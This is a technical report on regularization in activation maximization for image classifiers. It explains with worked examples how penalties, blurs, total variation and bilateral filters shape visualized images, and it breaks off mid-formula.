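# Regularization and transformation robustness in activation maximization

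## The optimization loop and the places where a constraint can enter

Activation maximization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses one part of a trained network, starts from an image of random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to make that part respond more strongly. The final image may show what the part detects, such as a dog's muzzle or the grain of wood. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named the technique, which is now also called "feature visualization".

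Without constraints, activation maximization mostly produces noise. Researchers have therefore added constraints, called regularizers, that favour some images over others, such as limits on pixel values, blurs, schedules that move from small images to large ones, and random shifts and rotations. Each regularizer reflects a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible. Nearly all regularizers fit into one short loop of code, and much of their behaviour depends on where in the loop they act.

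Searching a large collection of photographs for the ones that most excite part of a network is easier than optimizing an image to excite it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization is still worthwhile because it separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely accompany the cause. For example, in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), images optimized for the class "dumbbell" came out with muscular arms attached. An arm would not have stood out in a photograph of a dumbbell, but its appearance in an optimized image suggests that the arm itself raises the dumbbell score.

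### The unit and the update

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below. One filter's output at one position is a neuron, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. The last layer has one output per class ("gorilla", "banana"). A researcher can target a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. In this report, "unit" means the chosen target. Its activation, a(x), is a single number that the network computes from the image x. For a channel, that number combines the filter's outputs at all positions.

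A class output can be a raw score or a probability. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another. With two classes, scores of 3 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and so do scores of 0 and −3. An optimizer can therefore raise the probability of "gorilla" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the raw score for this reason. They also tried maximizing the probability and got poor images. Olah and colleagues also got poor images this way but are less sure why; it may simply be harder to optimize through the softmax.

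The image is an array of numbers. In the experiments of Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, it has 227 × 227 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in all. The gradient ∂a/∂x has the same shape. For each of those numbers it gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number alone increased a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. The update is then

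x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. Training uses gradients to change the weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

A linear unit that depends on only two pixels, with a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, has the gradient (2, −1) everywhere. With a step size of η = 0.1, every step adds 0.2 to the first pixel, subtracts 0.1 from the second, and raises the activation by 0.5. The image comes to resemble the unit's weights, as intended, but its pixel values grow without limit. Erhan and colleagues avoided this growth by searching only among images with a fixed norm. They point out that the best input for a first-layer unit is then proportional to its filter. Deeper units are not linear, so their gradient changes with the image, and the loop has to recompute it at every step.

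The researcher fills the image with random values and passes it through the network to get the activation. A backward pass gives the gradient, the update changes every pixel slightly, and the new image goes through the network again. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Later work mostly fixes the number of steps in advance. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) used 300 in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, and Olah and colleagues used 2,560. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still used the loop in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, running 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

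The choice of starting image matters. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. Audun Øygard, who published some of the early class visualizations, reports in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) that the gradient is usually zero when starting from a blank image, because the standard activation function outputs zero for every negative input. Replacing that function with a "leaky" version, which lets a little of the negative signal through, fixed the problem.

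Different random starts can also produce different images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starts per unit on networks trained on 28 × 28 handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true for 20 × 20 patches. An image the size of a photograph is therefore best read as one of several that the optimization could have produced for that unit.

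### Spatial frequency

Many regularizers act on fine detail and leave coarse structure alone. The usual measure of this difference is spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness alternates across the image, in cycles per pixel. Here are three rows of eight pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

```
0.125 cycles per pixel     50   85  100   85   50   15    0   15
0.25  cycles per pixel     50  100   50    0   50  100   50    0
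0.5   cycles per pixel    100    0  100    0  100    0  100    0
```

The bottom row flips at every pixel, and nothing can alternate faster, so 0.5 is the maximum frequency. Blurring weakens fast alternation more than slow alternation. For example, averaging each value with its right-hand neighbour, wrapping round at the end, turns the bottom row into a flat 50, while the top row keeps about 92 percent of its swing.

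Any image is a sum of such waves, running in all directions, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave it contains. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, since a pixel of sky or fur usually resembles the pixel beside it. Yosinski and colleagues describe the power spectrum of natural images as 1/f, falling as the frequency f rises. Sharp edges also depend on high frequencies, so a constraint that removes high frequencies indiscriminately will soften edges as well as reduce noise.

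### What goes wrong without constraints

According to Yosinski and colleagues, an unconstrained run tends to produce extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of a common motif with no overall arrangement. Olah and colleagues say that some of what the unit really detects appears if the run is long enough, but the high-frequency patterns dominate, and careful tuning of the step size does not remove them. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In both cases the network responds strongly to something that hardly ever occurs in a photograph.

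Why high frequencies in particular? Part of the answer lies in two common operations that shrink the image as it moves through the network. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time instead of one. Pooling keeps one number from each small block of values, usually the largest. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small worked example of the effect of striding. The image is 16 × 16, the filter has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and it moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. In the gradient of the summed output, every second pixel of every second row is therefore −1, and all the other pixels are 1. That pattern repeats every two pixels, so it has the maximum frequency. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, the gradient at every pixel away from the border would be the sum of all four weights, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the pattern would vanish.

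Max-pooling has a similar effect, because the backward pass sends the gradient only to the pixel that held the largest value in its block. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured this in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. High-frequency power in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step and was clearly lower when average-pooling was used instead. An untrained copy of the network behaved much the same, so at least this part of the noise comes from the architecture, not from training.

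That explanation is probably incomplete. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another: later layers may need larger weights to use the weak high-frequency signals from the first layer, and those weights would amplify high-frequency changes to the image in the backward pass. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest had 5.4. Two years later, Olah and colleagues wrote that nobody fully understood why the patterns form.

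### Four places for a constraint

The researcher can add a **penalty to the objective** by subtracting a term R(x) that is large for implausible images, so that the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x). Simonyan and colleagues subtracted λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. In the two-pixel example, the pixel values then stop growing at x = (2, −1)/(2λ), where the gradients of the activation and the penalty are equal. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the problem as a minimization, which only flips the signs, and penalize pixel intensity and differences between neighbouring pixels. They call the result a natural pre-image, meaning an image that has a specified effect on the network and also looks natural. Penalty weights are hard to set because a small weight has no effect, while a large one makes the search neglect the unit's activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled each term to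 be around 1 for a reasonable image, and found that this avoided much of the retuning from one network to the next.

**An operator after each step.** Yosinski and colleagues apply a function r directly to the image once the gradient step is done:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here r returns a slightly more regular version of whatever image it receives, for example a blurred one. Some operators are equivalent to penalties. Shrinking every pixel by 1 percent, for instance, is the same as a gradient step on a penalty proportional to the squared pixel values. But operators are more general, because some don't correspond to the gradient of any penalty. For example, the one-sided average used above on the rows of pixels makes each pixel depend on its right-hand neighbour but not the reverse, whereas the gradient of a smooth penalty always couples two pixels equally in both directions. With such an operator,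 there may be no formula for what the finished image maximizes.

**A random transformation before the forward pass.** The loop shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, and the network processes the altered copy. Random shifts of a few pixels are called jitter. Transformation robustness is the broader requirement that an image still excite the unit after such changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi express jitter as maximizing the average activation over all possible shifts. The loop draws one new shift per step instead of computing that average, and the effects of the shifts average out over many steps. The alternating row of pixels above shows why this might help. Shifting 100 0 100 0 by one pixel gives its opposite, 0 100 0 100, so a pattern that raises the unit's activation in one position may well lower it in the next.

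**A filter on the gradient.** The loop can also smooth ∂a/∂x before adding it to the image, which has a different effect from blurring the image itself. Suppose a filter halves the strength of some fine pattern, and the unfiltered gradient would add the same amount g of that pattern at every step. Filtering the gradient adds g/2 per step, so after 1,000 steps the pattern has strength 500g. Filtering the image after each step also halves what has already built up, so the pattern levels off at strength g. A filtered gradient therefore slows the growth of high frequencies but still lets them build up if the gradient keeps adding them. For this reason, Olah and colleagues doubt that it counts as a regularizer. They call it preconditioning, a standard term in optimization for changing how fast the search moves in each direction without changing the objective.

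All four fit into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
x = random noise
repeat N times:
    t = a random shift, rotation and rescaling
    score = a(t(x)) - R(x)        # TRANSFORMATION t and PENALTY R
    g = gradient of score with respect to x
    g = F(g)                      # GRADIENT FILTER F
    x = x + eta * g
    x = r(x)                      # OPERATOR r
return x
```

Setting R to zero and having t, F and r leave their inputs unchanged leaves the bare loop. Published programs usually add constraints in two or more of these places. Google's DeepDream notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses a transformation, the random shift, and an operator, the clipping. It shifts the image at random, runs the forward and backward passes, takes a step, shifts the image back, and clips the pixels to the valid range. The notebook also divides the gradient by its average absolute size, which keeps the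 step about the same size whatever the scale of the unit's activations.

Descriptions of these programs can mislead about which slot a method uses. *Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with blurring the gradient, but Øygard's code, in the notebook *deepdraw mixing classes*, takes the gradient step first and then blurs the image. The blur is therefore an operator, which by the arithmetic above is much harsher on fine detail. The code's README, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, acknowledges that it grew out of Google's code. Google released that code on 1 July 2015, in the blog post *DeepDream* (2015), and by 4 August Øygard's follow-up post, *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), was already referring back to the first class images. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), Mike Tyka credits Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters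 this way, and replaces the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths noise but preserves edges.

One line of work falls outside the four slots. Olah and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Anh Nguyen and colleagues that uses a second network, trained to generate realistic images. The method searches over that network's inputs, rather than over pixels, for one whose output excites the unit. The constraint is a learned prior, because the search can produce only images that the second network can generate. The table lists the main works by date.

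| Date | Work | What it added | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Erhan and colleagues | The technique itself; image rescaled to a fixed norm | Operator |
| December 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues | Squared-pixel penalty, on ImageNet classifiers | Penalty |
| November 2014; extended April 2016 | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Natural pre-images and total variation; jitter in the 2016 version | Penalty, transformation |
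| 2015 | Yosinski and colleagues | Blurring and clipping of weak pixels | Operator |
| June–July 2015 | Mordvintsev and colleagues (Inceptionism, DeepDream) | Jitter; optimization at several image sizes | Transformation |
| By August 2015 | Øygard, *deepdraw mixing classes* | Blur that narrows during the run | Operator |
| February 2016 | Tyka, *Class visualization with bilateral filters* | Edge-preserving filter | Operator |
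| 2016 | Nguyen and colleagues | Generator network as a learned prior | Replaces the pixels as the thing optimized |
| November 2017 | Olah and colleagues | Preconditioning combined with jitter, rotation and scaling | Gradient filter, transformation |

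## Limiting the size of pixel values

The simplest regularizers limit how large the pixel values can grow. Most image classifiers subtract the average training image from their input, so a value of zero means an average pixel rather than a black one, and doubling every value doubles the contrast.

Without a limit on pixel values, gradient ascent can raise the activation just by raising the contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in a network without normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, the activations scale with the range of the image's pixel values. Gradient ascent can then keep increasing the activation indefinitely without changing what the image depicts. In a network with normalization layers, rescaling the image has no effect on the output, so maximizing the activation does not keep the contrast within a sensible range.

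The proportion between contrast and activation is exact only if the network has no biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. With biases, something similar still happens at high contrast. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built on the ReLU, the standard activation function, which turns an input z into max(0, z). Such a network divides the space of images into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. They prove that an image multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the activation follows a straight line. Here is a network with a single pixel:

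a(x) = max(0, x − 10) − 0.5 max(0, x − 50)

At x = 100, 200 and 400, the activation is 65, 115 and 215. Above x = 50, it rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in brightness, without limit. The same paper shows that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any image drives the probability of some class towards 1. The proof requires unlimited pixel values, so it doesn't apply when pixels have a fixed range.

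High contrast also puts the input outside the range the network was trained on. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the biases in the first few layers suit the range of pixel values in natural images. Those biases have little effect when the range is a hundred times larger.

### A fixed norm

Erhan and colleagues maximized the unit's total input plus its bias, before the activation function, while holding the image's norm ‖x‖ fixed. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They set it to ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset, and rescaled the image to that norm after every gradient step.

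Erhan and colleagues used a deep belief net and a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted images. Both kinds of network learn from unlabelled images, one layer at a time. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits, many of them artificially distorted, and 100,000 natural image patches. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits. On the natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief net produced gratings, and the autoencoders had units for corners. To check that these patterns were specific, Erhan and colleagues also showed each unit's optimized image to the other units, and found that each image mostly excited its own unit.

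For a linear unit a(x) = w·x, the solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖. In the earlier two-pixel example, w = (2, −1), so with ρ = 10, x* is about (8.9, −4.5).

A fixed norm limits the image as a whole but sets no separate limit on each pixel. A 28 × 28 image with every pixel at 0.3 has a norm of 8.4, and so does an image with one pixel at 8.4 and the rest at zero. Erhan and colleagues also tried keeping each pixel between 0 and 1, the range of the digit images, and got worse results. They did not think it mattered much if pixels fell outside that range, since they wanted something like a filter, which need not be a valid image.

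### The L2 penalty

Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and used a much larger network, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. They trained it on the ImageNet challenge's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which cover 1,000 classes.

The term they subtracted from the class score, λ‖x‖², is called an L2 penalty because ‖x‖ is the L2 norm. Since zero represents the average training image, the penalty pulls the result towards that average rather than towards black. They give no value for λ. Each of their images combines several aspects of a class, though Yosinski and colleagues later called the images only slightly discernible.

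For the linear unit, the penalized solution is x* = w/(2λ). With w = (2, −1) and λ = 0.05, the image is (20, −10) and its activation is 50. Doubling λ halves both pixels and the activation but leaves the pattern unchanged. Fixing the norm at ρ gives the same image if λ = ‖w‖/(2ρ). The two methods differ when a researcher reuses the same λ or ρ for another unit. If that unit's weights are ten times as large, the penalty gives an image with ten times the contrast, whereas the fixed norm gives both units the same contrast.

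This equivalence extends beyond linear units. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the image by a positive factor scales the activation by the same factor. Write the image as su, a contrast s times a pattern u of norm 1. The objective becomes s·a(u) − λs², which is largest at s = a(u)/(2λ), where it equals a(u)²/(4λ). The best pattern is therefore the one with the largest a(u), whatever the value of λ, and the penalty affects only the contrast. Biases make this inexact, but it explains why an L2 penalty alone does so little to improve how an image looks.

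Researchers still use the penalty alongside other regularizers. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines it with a smoothing penalty and random transformations to visualize features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features. In one run, the image began as noise, then developed circles, and ended with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

### Shrinking the image after every step

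Yosinski and colleagues use an operator instead of a penalty. After each gradient step, they multiply the image by 1 − θ:

x ← (1 − θ)(x + η ∂a/∂x)

They call this L2 decay. Suppose the gradient is a constant g, as it is for a linear unit. The image stops changing when x = (1 − θ)(x + ηg), which gives

x = (1 − θ)ηg/θ

For θ = 0.3, the image settles at about 2.3ηg. It never grows larger than two or three gradient steps, and it comes within 3 percent of its final value after ten. With the matching penalty, λ = θ/(2η), the image settles a little higher, at ηg/θ or 3.3ηg, because the penalty doesn't shrink the newest step as the decay operator does. Halving η at a fixed θ halves the contrast of the final image, whereas halving it at a fixed λ only slows the approach to the same image.

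Of the four settings that Yosinski and colleagues selected from a random search, one has θ = 0.3, one has θ = 0.0001 and two have no decay. The setting with θ = 0.0001 produced most of their published images. At that strength, 1,000 steps with a constant gradient add up to 952ηg, compared with 1,000ηg without decay. Decay therefore had little effect on those images, and the blur used with it must have provided nearly all the regularization.

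### Why the noise survives

An L2 penalty ignores the arrangement of the pixels. These two rows of deviations from the average have the same sum of squares, 20,000:

```
one edge       -50  -50  -50  -50   50   50   50   50
alternating    -50   50  -50   50  -50   50  -50   50
```

The first could be the outline of an object, while the second is noise at the maximum frequency. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would also leave its penalty unchanged.

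Parseval's theorem makes the point general. If X₁, …, X_N are the Fourier coefficients of an image with N pixels, then

Σ xₙ² = (1/N) Σ |Xₖ|²

so the penalty λ‖x‖² equals (λ/N) Σ |Xₖ|². Every frequency has the same coefficient, λ/N, and a given amount of energy costs the same in a slow gradient of sky as in a checkerboard. For the linear unit, each frequency in the image is the corresponding frequency in the weights divided by 2λ. Raising λ reduces signal and noise by the same factor. Blurring, by contrast, acts like an L2 penalty whose strength rises with frequency, as *Feature Visualization* explains.

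The L2 penalty does limit extreme values. One pixel at 100 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred pixels at 10, so optimization produces such an extreme value only if the unit responds very strongly to that pixel. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists this family of penalties as a remedy for extreme pixels and lists smoothing separately as the remedy for high-frequency noise. The survey compares images of the same classes from seven methods. The L2 images still have high-frequency patterns, and the "bell pepper" image shows pieces of pepper scattered across the frame instead of one whole pepper.

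### A steeper penalty and a hard cap

Under an L2 penalty, a pixel with 32 times the weight of another ends up 32 times as far from the average. In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi raise the exponent from 2 to α = 6, to keep the values inside a target interval. The penalty is then the sum of |x|⁶ over all pixel values, known as an α-norm. For one pixel of the linear unit, the objective is wx − λx⁶, which peaks at

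x* = (w/(6λ))^(1/5)

The fifth root of 32 is 2, so a 32:1 ratio of weights becomes a 2:1 ratio of pixel values. Raising α further brings the ratio closer to 1:1. A plain limit on each pixel also gives 1:1, because there is no penalty below the limit and so every pixel with a nonzero weight reaches it.

| Constraint | Pixel with weight w | Ratio of two pixels with weights 32 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm ρ | ρw/‖w‖ | 32:1 |
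| L2 penalty | w/(2λ) | 32:1 |
| α-norm, α = 6 | (w/(6λ))^(1/5) | 2:1 |
| Hard cap alone | the cap, with the sign of w | 1:1 |

The compression makes faint noise in the weights more visible, because a pixel with 1/32 of another pixel's effect on the unit still ends up half as strong.

The 2016 version, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call a bounded range, combines a soft α-norm with a hard cap. The soft term averages (‖p‖/B)⁶ over the image, where ‖p‖ is the length of a pixel's vector of red, green and blue values and B = 80 is the typical length. A pixel of length 40 contributes 0.016, one of length 80 contributes 1, and one of length 160 contributes 64, so the penalty is almost flat over the ordinary range and very steep beyond it. The hard cap limits each pixel's length to 2B, or 160. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that pixels tended to saturate when they used the cap without the soft term. The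 last row of the table shows the same effect in the linear case.

Using the length of the colour vector also removes a bias against saturated colours. The 2014 penalty treated the three colour channels separately, so a pure red of (100, 0, 0) received nine times the penalty of a grey of the same length, (58, 58, 58). Mahendran and Vedaldi thought this might slightly distort the colours. The new term penalises the red and the grey equally. The cap, like the penalty, needs to apply to the length, because clipping each channel separately to ±160 allows vectors as long as 277.

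A steep penalty also requires care with the step size. Mahendran and Vedaldi calculate the step size that would bring a pixel from B to zero in one update under the penalty alone, B²/α or about 1,067, and start at a hundredth of it. With plain gradient steps of that size, the penalty moves a pixel at 80 toward zero by 0.8 and a pixel at 160 by 26. A pixel at 320 would move by 819 and land at −499, farther from zero than it started. The hard cap keeps pixels out of the range where this can happen.

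Similar bounds have been applied to image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualizes units in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by directly optimizing the latent, a compressed array of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Latent values mostly lie between −3 and 3, and values outside that range decode into oversaturated, overexposed images. A range penalty averages the squared distance of each value from this range, so a value of 2 adds 0 to the sum being averaged, 4 adds 1 and 5 adds 4. A second penalty keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. An array of N values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has norm √N, so this penalty is a soft form of the fixed norm from 2009.

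Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the settings by eye, on 30 channels of one layer and 30 features from a sparse autoencoder. A light range penalty improved the results for both groups, but they kept the second penalty only for the autoencoder features. For one such feature, that penalty and stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into clean, cable-like shapes that matched the images in the dataset.

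### Setting unimportant pixels to zero

Limiting the size of pixel values still leaves small values across the image. The gradient is rarely exactly zero at any pixel, so even the background develops a faint pattern that slightly increases the unit's activation. To show only the main object, Yosinski and colleagues introduced two operators that set the other pixels to zero.

One operator computes the norm (length) of each pixel's colour vector and sets pixels whose norm is below a chosen percentile to zero. This removes faint background, whether or not the unit responds to it.

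The other removes pixels with a **small contribution** to the activation. The direct way to measure a contribution is to zero one pixel and see how much the activation changes, but a 227 × 227 image would need 51,529 forward passes for each update. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimate it from a single gradient, as

|Σ x∘∇a|

which means multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding up the three channels and taking the absolute value. This operator can clear a bright pixel that the unit ignores. Take a grey pixel with value 10 and gradient 5, and another with value 100 and gradient 0.1. Their contributions are 50 and 10, so the contribution rule drops the second pixel first, while the norm rule drops the first.

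Because of the absolute value, pixels that strongly lower the activation stay in the image. Zeroing them would raise the activation, but Yosinski and colleagues rely on gradient ascent to adjust them instead, since a sudden large change could take the image outside the range where the estimate is accurate.

For a linear unit with an L2 penalty, the two rules select the same pixels because the image and the gradient are both proportional to the weights. The rules can differ only when a pixel's brightness no longer matches its current effect on the unit, which happens in deeper layers where the gradient changes during optimization.

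### When the setting is too strong

In the tests by Yosinski and colleagues, too much L2 decay made the optimization fail. A unit with a threshold shows how this can happen. Let a(x) = max(0, w·x − 1), again with w = (2, −1). If the unit is active, the best penalized score is ‖w‖²/(4λ) − 1, or 5/(4λ) − 1. A blank image scores 0, so when λ exceeds 1.25, the blank image has the highest possible score.

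Decay can also blank the image early in the optimization. At θ = 0.3, it reduces the starting noise to 3 percent of its original strength in ten steps. If the unit stops activating during that time, its gradient becomes zero and the optimization can't rebuild the image. An activation no higher than that of a blank image suggests this has happened. The remedy is weaker decay or a larger step.

Excessive clipping makes an image harder to interpret. The thresholds are percentiles, so the operators delete a fixed share of the pixels regardless of how many matter. One of the four selected settings clips contribution at the 90th percentile, which leaves about 5,150 of the 51,529 pixels after each round. It is also hard for a deleted pixel to return, because it has only one gradient step to pass the threshold before the next round. These operators suit a unit that detects a compact object, but they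 remove part of what the researcher wants to see when a unit responds to a texture that fills the frame.

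## Smoothing the image with total variation, blur and edge-preserving filters

A limit on pixel values applies to each pixel separately, so it can penalize an object's outline and maximum-frequency noise equally. Smoothing regularizers compare neighbouring pixels instead. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbours, a Gaussian blur averages neighbours, and a bilateral filter averages only neighbours with similar values.

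### Total variation

Mahendran and Vedaldi use this penalty:

R(x) = 1/(HWV^β) · Σ [ (x(v, u+1, k) − x(v, u, k))² + (x(v+1, u, k) − x(v, u, k))² ]^(β/2)

The image has height H and width W, and the sum runs over its rows v, columns u and colour channels k. The square brackets contain the squared differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. V is the typical size of these differences, and dividing by HWV^β keeps the penalty near 1 for a reasonable image. Mahendran and Vedaldi set V to B/6.5, which is about 12 with their value of B = 80.

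The exponent β determines whether one large change costs more than several small ones. Here brightness rises from 0 to 1 in two ways:

```
step    0    0      0     0      1
ramp    0    0.25   0.5   0.75   1
```

The step has a single difference of 1, and the ramp has four differences of 0.25. Without the constant in front, the costs are:

| β | Step | Ramp over four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
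| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Setting β = 1 gives standard total variation (TV), which penalizes a sharp edge no more than a gradual one because only the total change matters. At β = 2, spreading the same change over four pixels cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the optimization softens edges.

Sharp edges are desirable, but β = 1 also leaves isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw them when they reconstructed photographs from a network's activations, and they trace them to the layers that shrink the image. Those layers in effect sample the image at spaced-out points, and the penalty determines what happens in between. At β = 1, a flat patch costs roughly its height times its perimeter. The cheapest way to give a sampled pixel the value the network needs is then to change that pixel and leave its surroundings alone. Two small patches on a background of zeros illustrate this:

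```
spike              spread
0   0   0          0      0.25   0
0   1   0          0.25   1      0.25
0   0   0          0      0.25   0
```

At β = 1, the penalty is 3.41 for the spike and 4.70 for the spread version. At β = 2, it is 4 for the spike and 3 for the spread version, so the spike no longer has the lower penalty.

Values of β below 1 match the statistics of photographs better, because most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. But Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such values make the spikes worse. They tried 1.5 and 2, which both removed the spikes but gave blurrier images than β = 1. Their 2014 paper describes the β = 2 result as washed out, though they made 2 their default in 2016.

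TV can also serve as an operator. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, follow every gradient step with 100 iterations of a separate algorithm that lowers the image's TV while keeping it close to the current image, with a weight λ controlling how close. Suppose a flat patch with perimeter P and area A stands out from its background by c₀. Minimizing P·c + (λ/2)A(c − c₀)² over its new height c lowers the patch by P/(λA). A single pixel has a perimeter of 4 and an area of 1, so it drops by 4/λ. A 20 × 20 patch has a perimeter of 80 and an area of 400, so it drops by only 0.2/λ, and its border stays sharp. A larger λ means less smoothing here, whereas a larger weight on a TV penalty means more.

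### The cost of each frequency

At β = 2, the penalty gives more weight to higher spatial frequencies. Subtracting each pixel of a wave from its neighbour gives another wave of the same frequency f, with its amplitude multiplied by 2 sin(πf), so the squared differences add up to 4 sin²(πf) times the sum of the squared pixel values. An L2 penalty has the same weight at every frequency, whereas this one has a weight of 4 for the finest pattern, at f = 0.5, about 41 times its weight of 0.098 at f = 0.05. In two dimensions, the weights for the horizontal and vertical frequencies add up, so a checkerboard, which alternates along both axes, has the highest weight, 8.

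For a linear unit, each frequency component of the resulting image equals the same component of the unit's weights divided by 2λ·4 sin²(πf), where f is the frequency and λ is now the strength of the smoothing penalty. If the weights contain equal amounts of f = 0.05 and f = 0.5, the finer pattern, at f = 0.5, comes out 41 times fainter than the coarser one.

The penalty's weight is zero at f = 0, because a uniform image has no differences to penalize, however bright it is. Smoothing therefore has to be combined with a limit on pixel values, and Mahendran and Vedaldi use both. They attribute the large green regions in some of their reconstructions to the networks rather than the smoothing, because the penalty treats the three colour channels alike.

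### Blurring after each step

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weight at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. Along one row with σ = 1, a pixel's own value gets 40 percent of the weight, each adjacent pixel 24 percent, and each pixel two places away 5 percent.

Blurring a wave gives a weaker wave of the same frequency. The factor by which it weakens is the transfer function

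h(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Yosinski and colleagues apply the blur as an operator, after the gradient step. Suppose the gradient adds the same amount ηG of some frequency at every step. That frequency stops growing when x = h(x + ηG), which gives

x = hηG/(1 − h)

This is the result for L2 decay with θ = 1 − h, so a blur is decay with a separate rate for each frequency. At σ = 1, each step removes 18 percent of a wave at f = 0.1 and more than 99 percent of a wave at f = 0.5.

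| Frequency f | Weight in the β = 2 penalty | h(f) for σ = 1 | Final strength, in units of ηG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.95 | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

(The formula assumes a continuous Gaussian. One sampled at whole pixels lets through about twice as much at f = 0.5, which is still very little.)

The two methods behave alike at low frequencies, and Yosinski and colleagues describe total variation as similar in effect to blurring. At high frequencies, blurring suppresses the image much more strongly. With the β = 2 penalty, a wave at f = 0.5 ends up 41 times weaker than one at f = 0.05, while blurring at every step makes it more than a thousand times weaker. Like total variation, blurring does not change the average brightness, since h(0) = 1, so it also needs a separate limit on pixel values.

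Blurring takes more computation than the other operators that Yosinski and colleagues tested, so they blur only every few steps. This works because one wider blur can replace several narrow ones. Applying the blur n times raises h to the power n, which is the same as blurring once with width σ√n, so four blurs with σ = 0.5 equal one with σ = 1. The equivalence is only approximate in the optimization loop, because gradient steps come between the blurs, but the image changes little in so few steps. Ending the run on a blur is sensible because the finest patterns are weakest just after one and grow by ηG at each step until the next.

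Yosinski and colleagues selected four settings, three of which blur the image every fourth step. Two of these use a blur width of 0.5 and one uses 1.0. For the "gorilla" class, the setting with the wider blur produced mostly low-frequency patterns, and the setting without a blur produced high-frequency ones. The researchers judged the setting with the wider blur the best single choice, but they recommend looking at the images from all four settings together.

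### The cost to edges and textures

Both methods penalize a pattern for being fine, whether or not the unit responds to it in photographs. This is the main objection to them in *Feature Visualization*: they discourage real edges along with the noise. One blur with σ = 1 has this effect on a sharp edge:

```
before    0    0    0    0   100   100   100   100
after     0    0    6   30    70    94   100   100
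```

After each blur, the optimization can rebuild edges only as fast as the gradient supplies high frequencies, and the next blur removes most of them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reduces this loss by shrinking the blur radius during the run, as Øygard's code had done. A gentler option is to smooth the gradient instead of the image.

In *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, Tyka replaced the blur with a bilateral filter. The post shows images for seven classes from GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, including tarantula, pelican and artichoke, but no images made with an ordinary blur for comparison. *Feature Visualization* describes the filter as a slight improvement.

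### How a bilateral filter works

The filter is older than its use on neural networks. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, gave it its name, and Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues (2009), in *Bilateral Filtering*, trace the idea back to 1995. The new value of pixel p is

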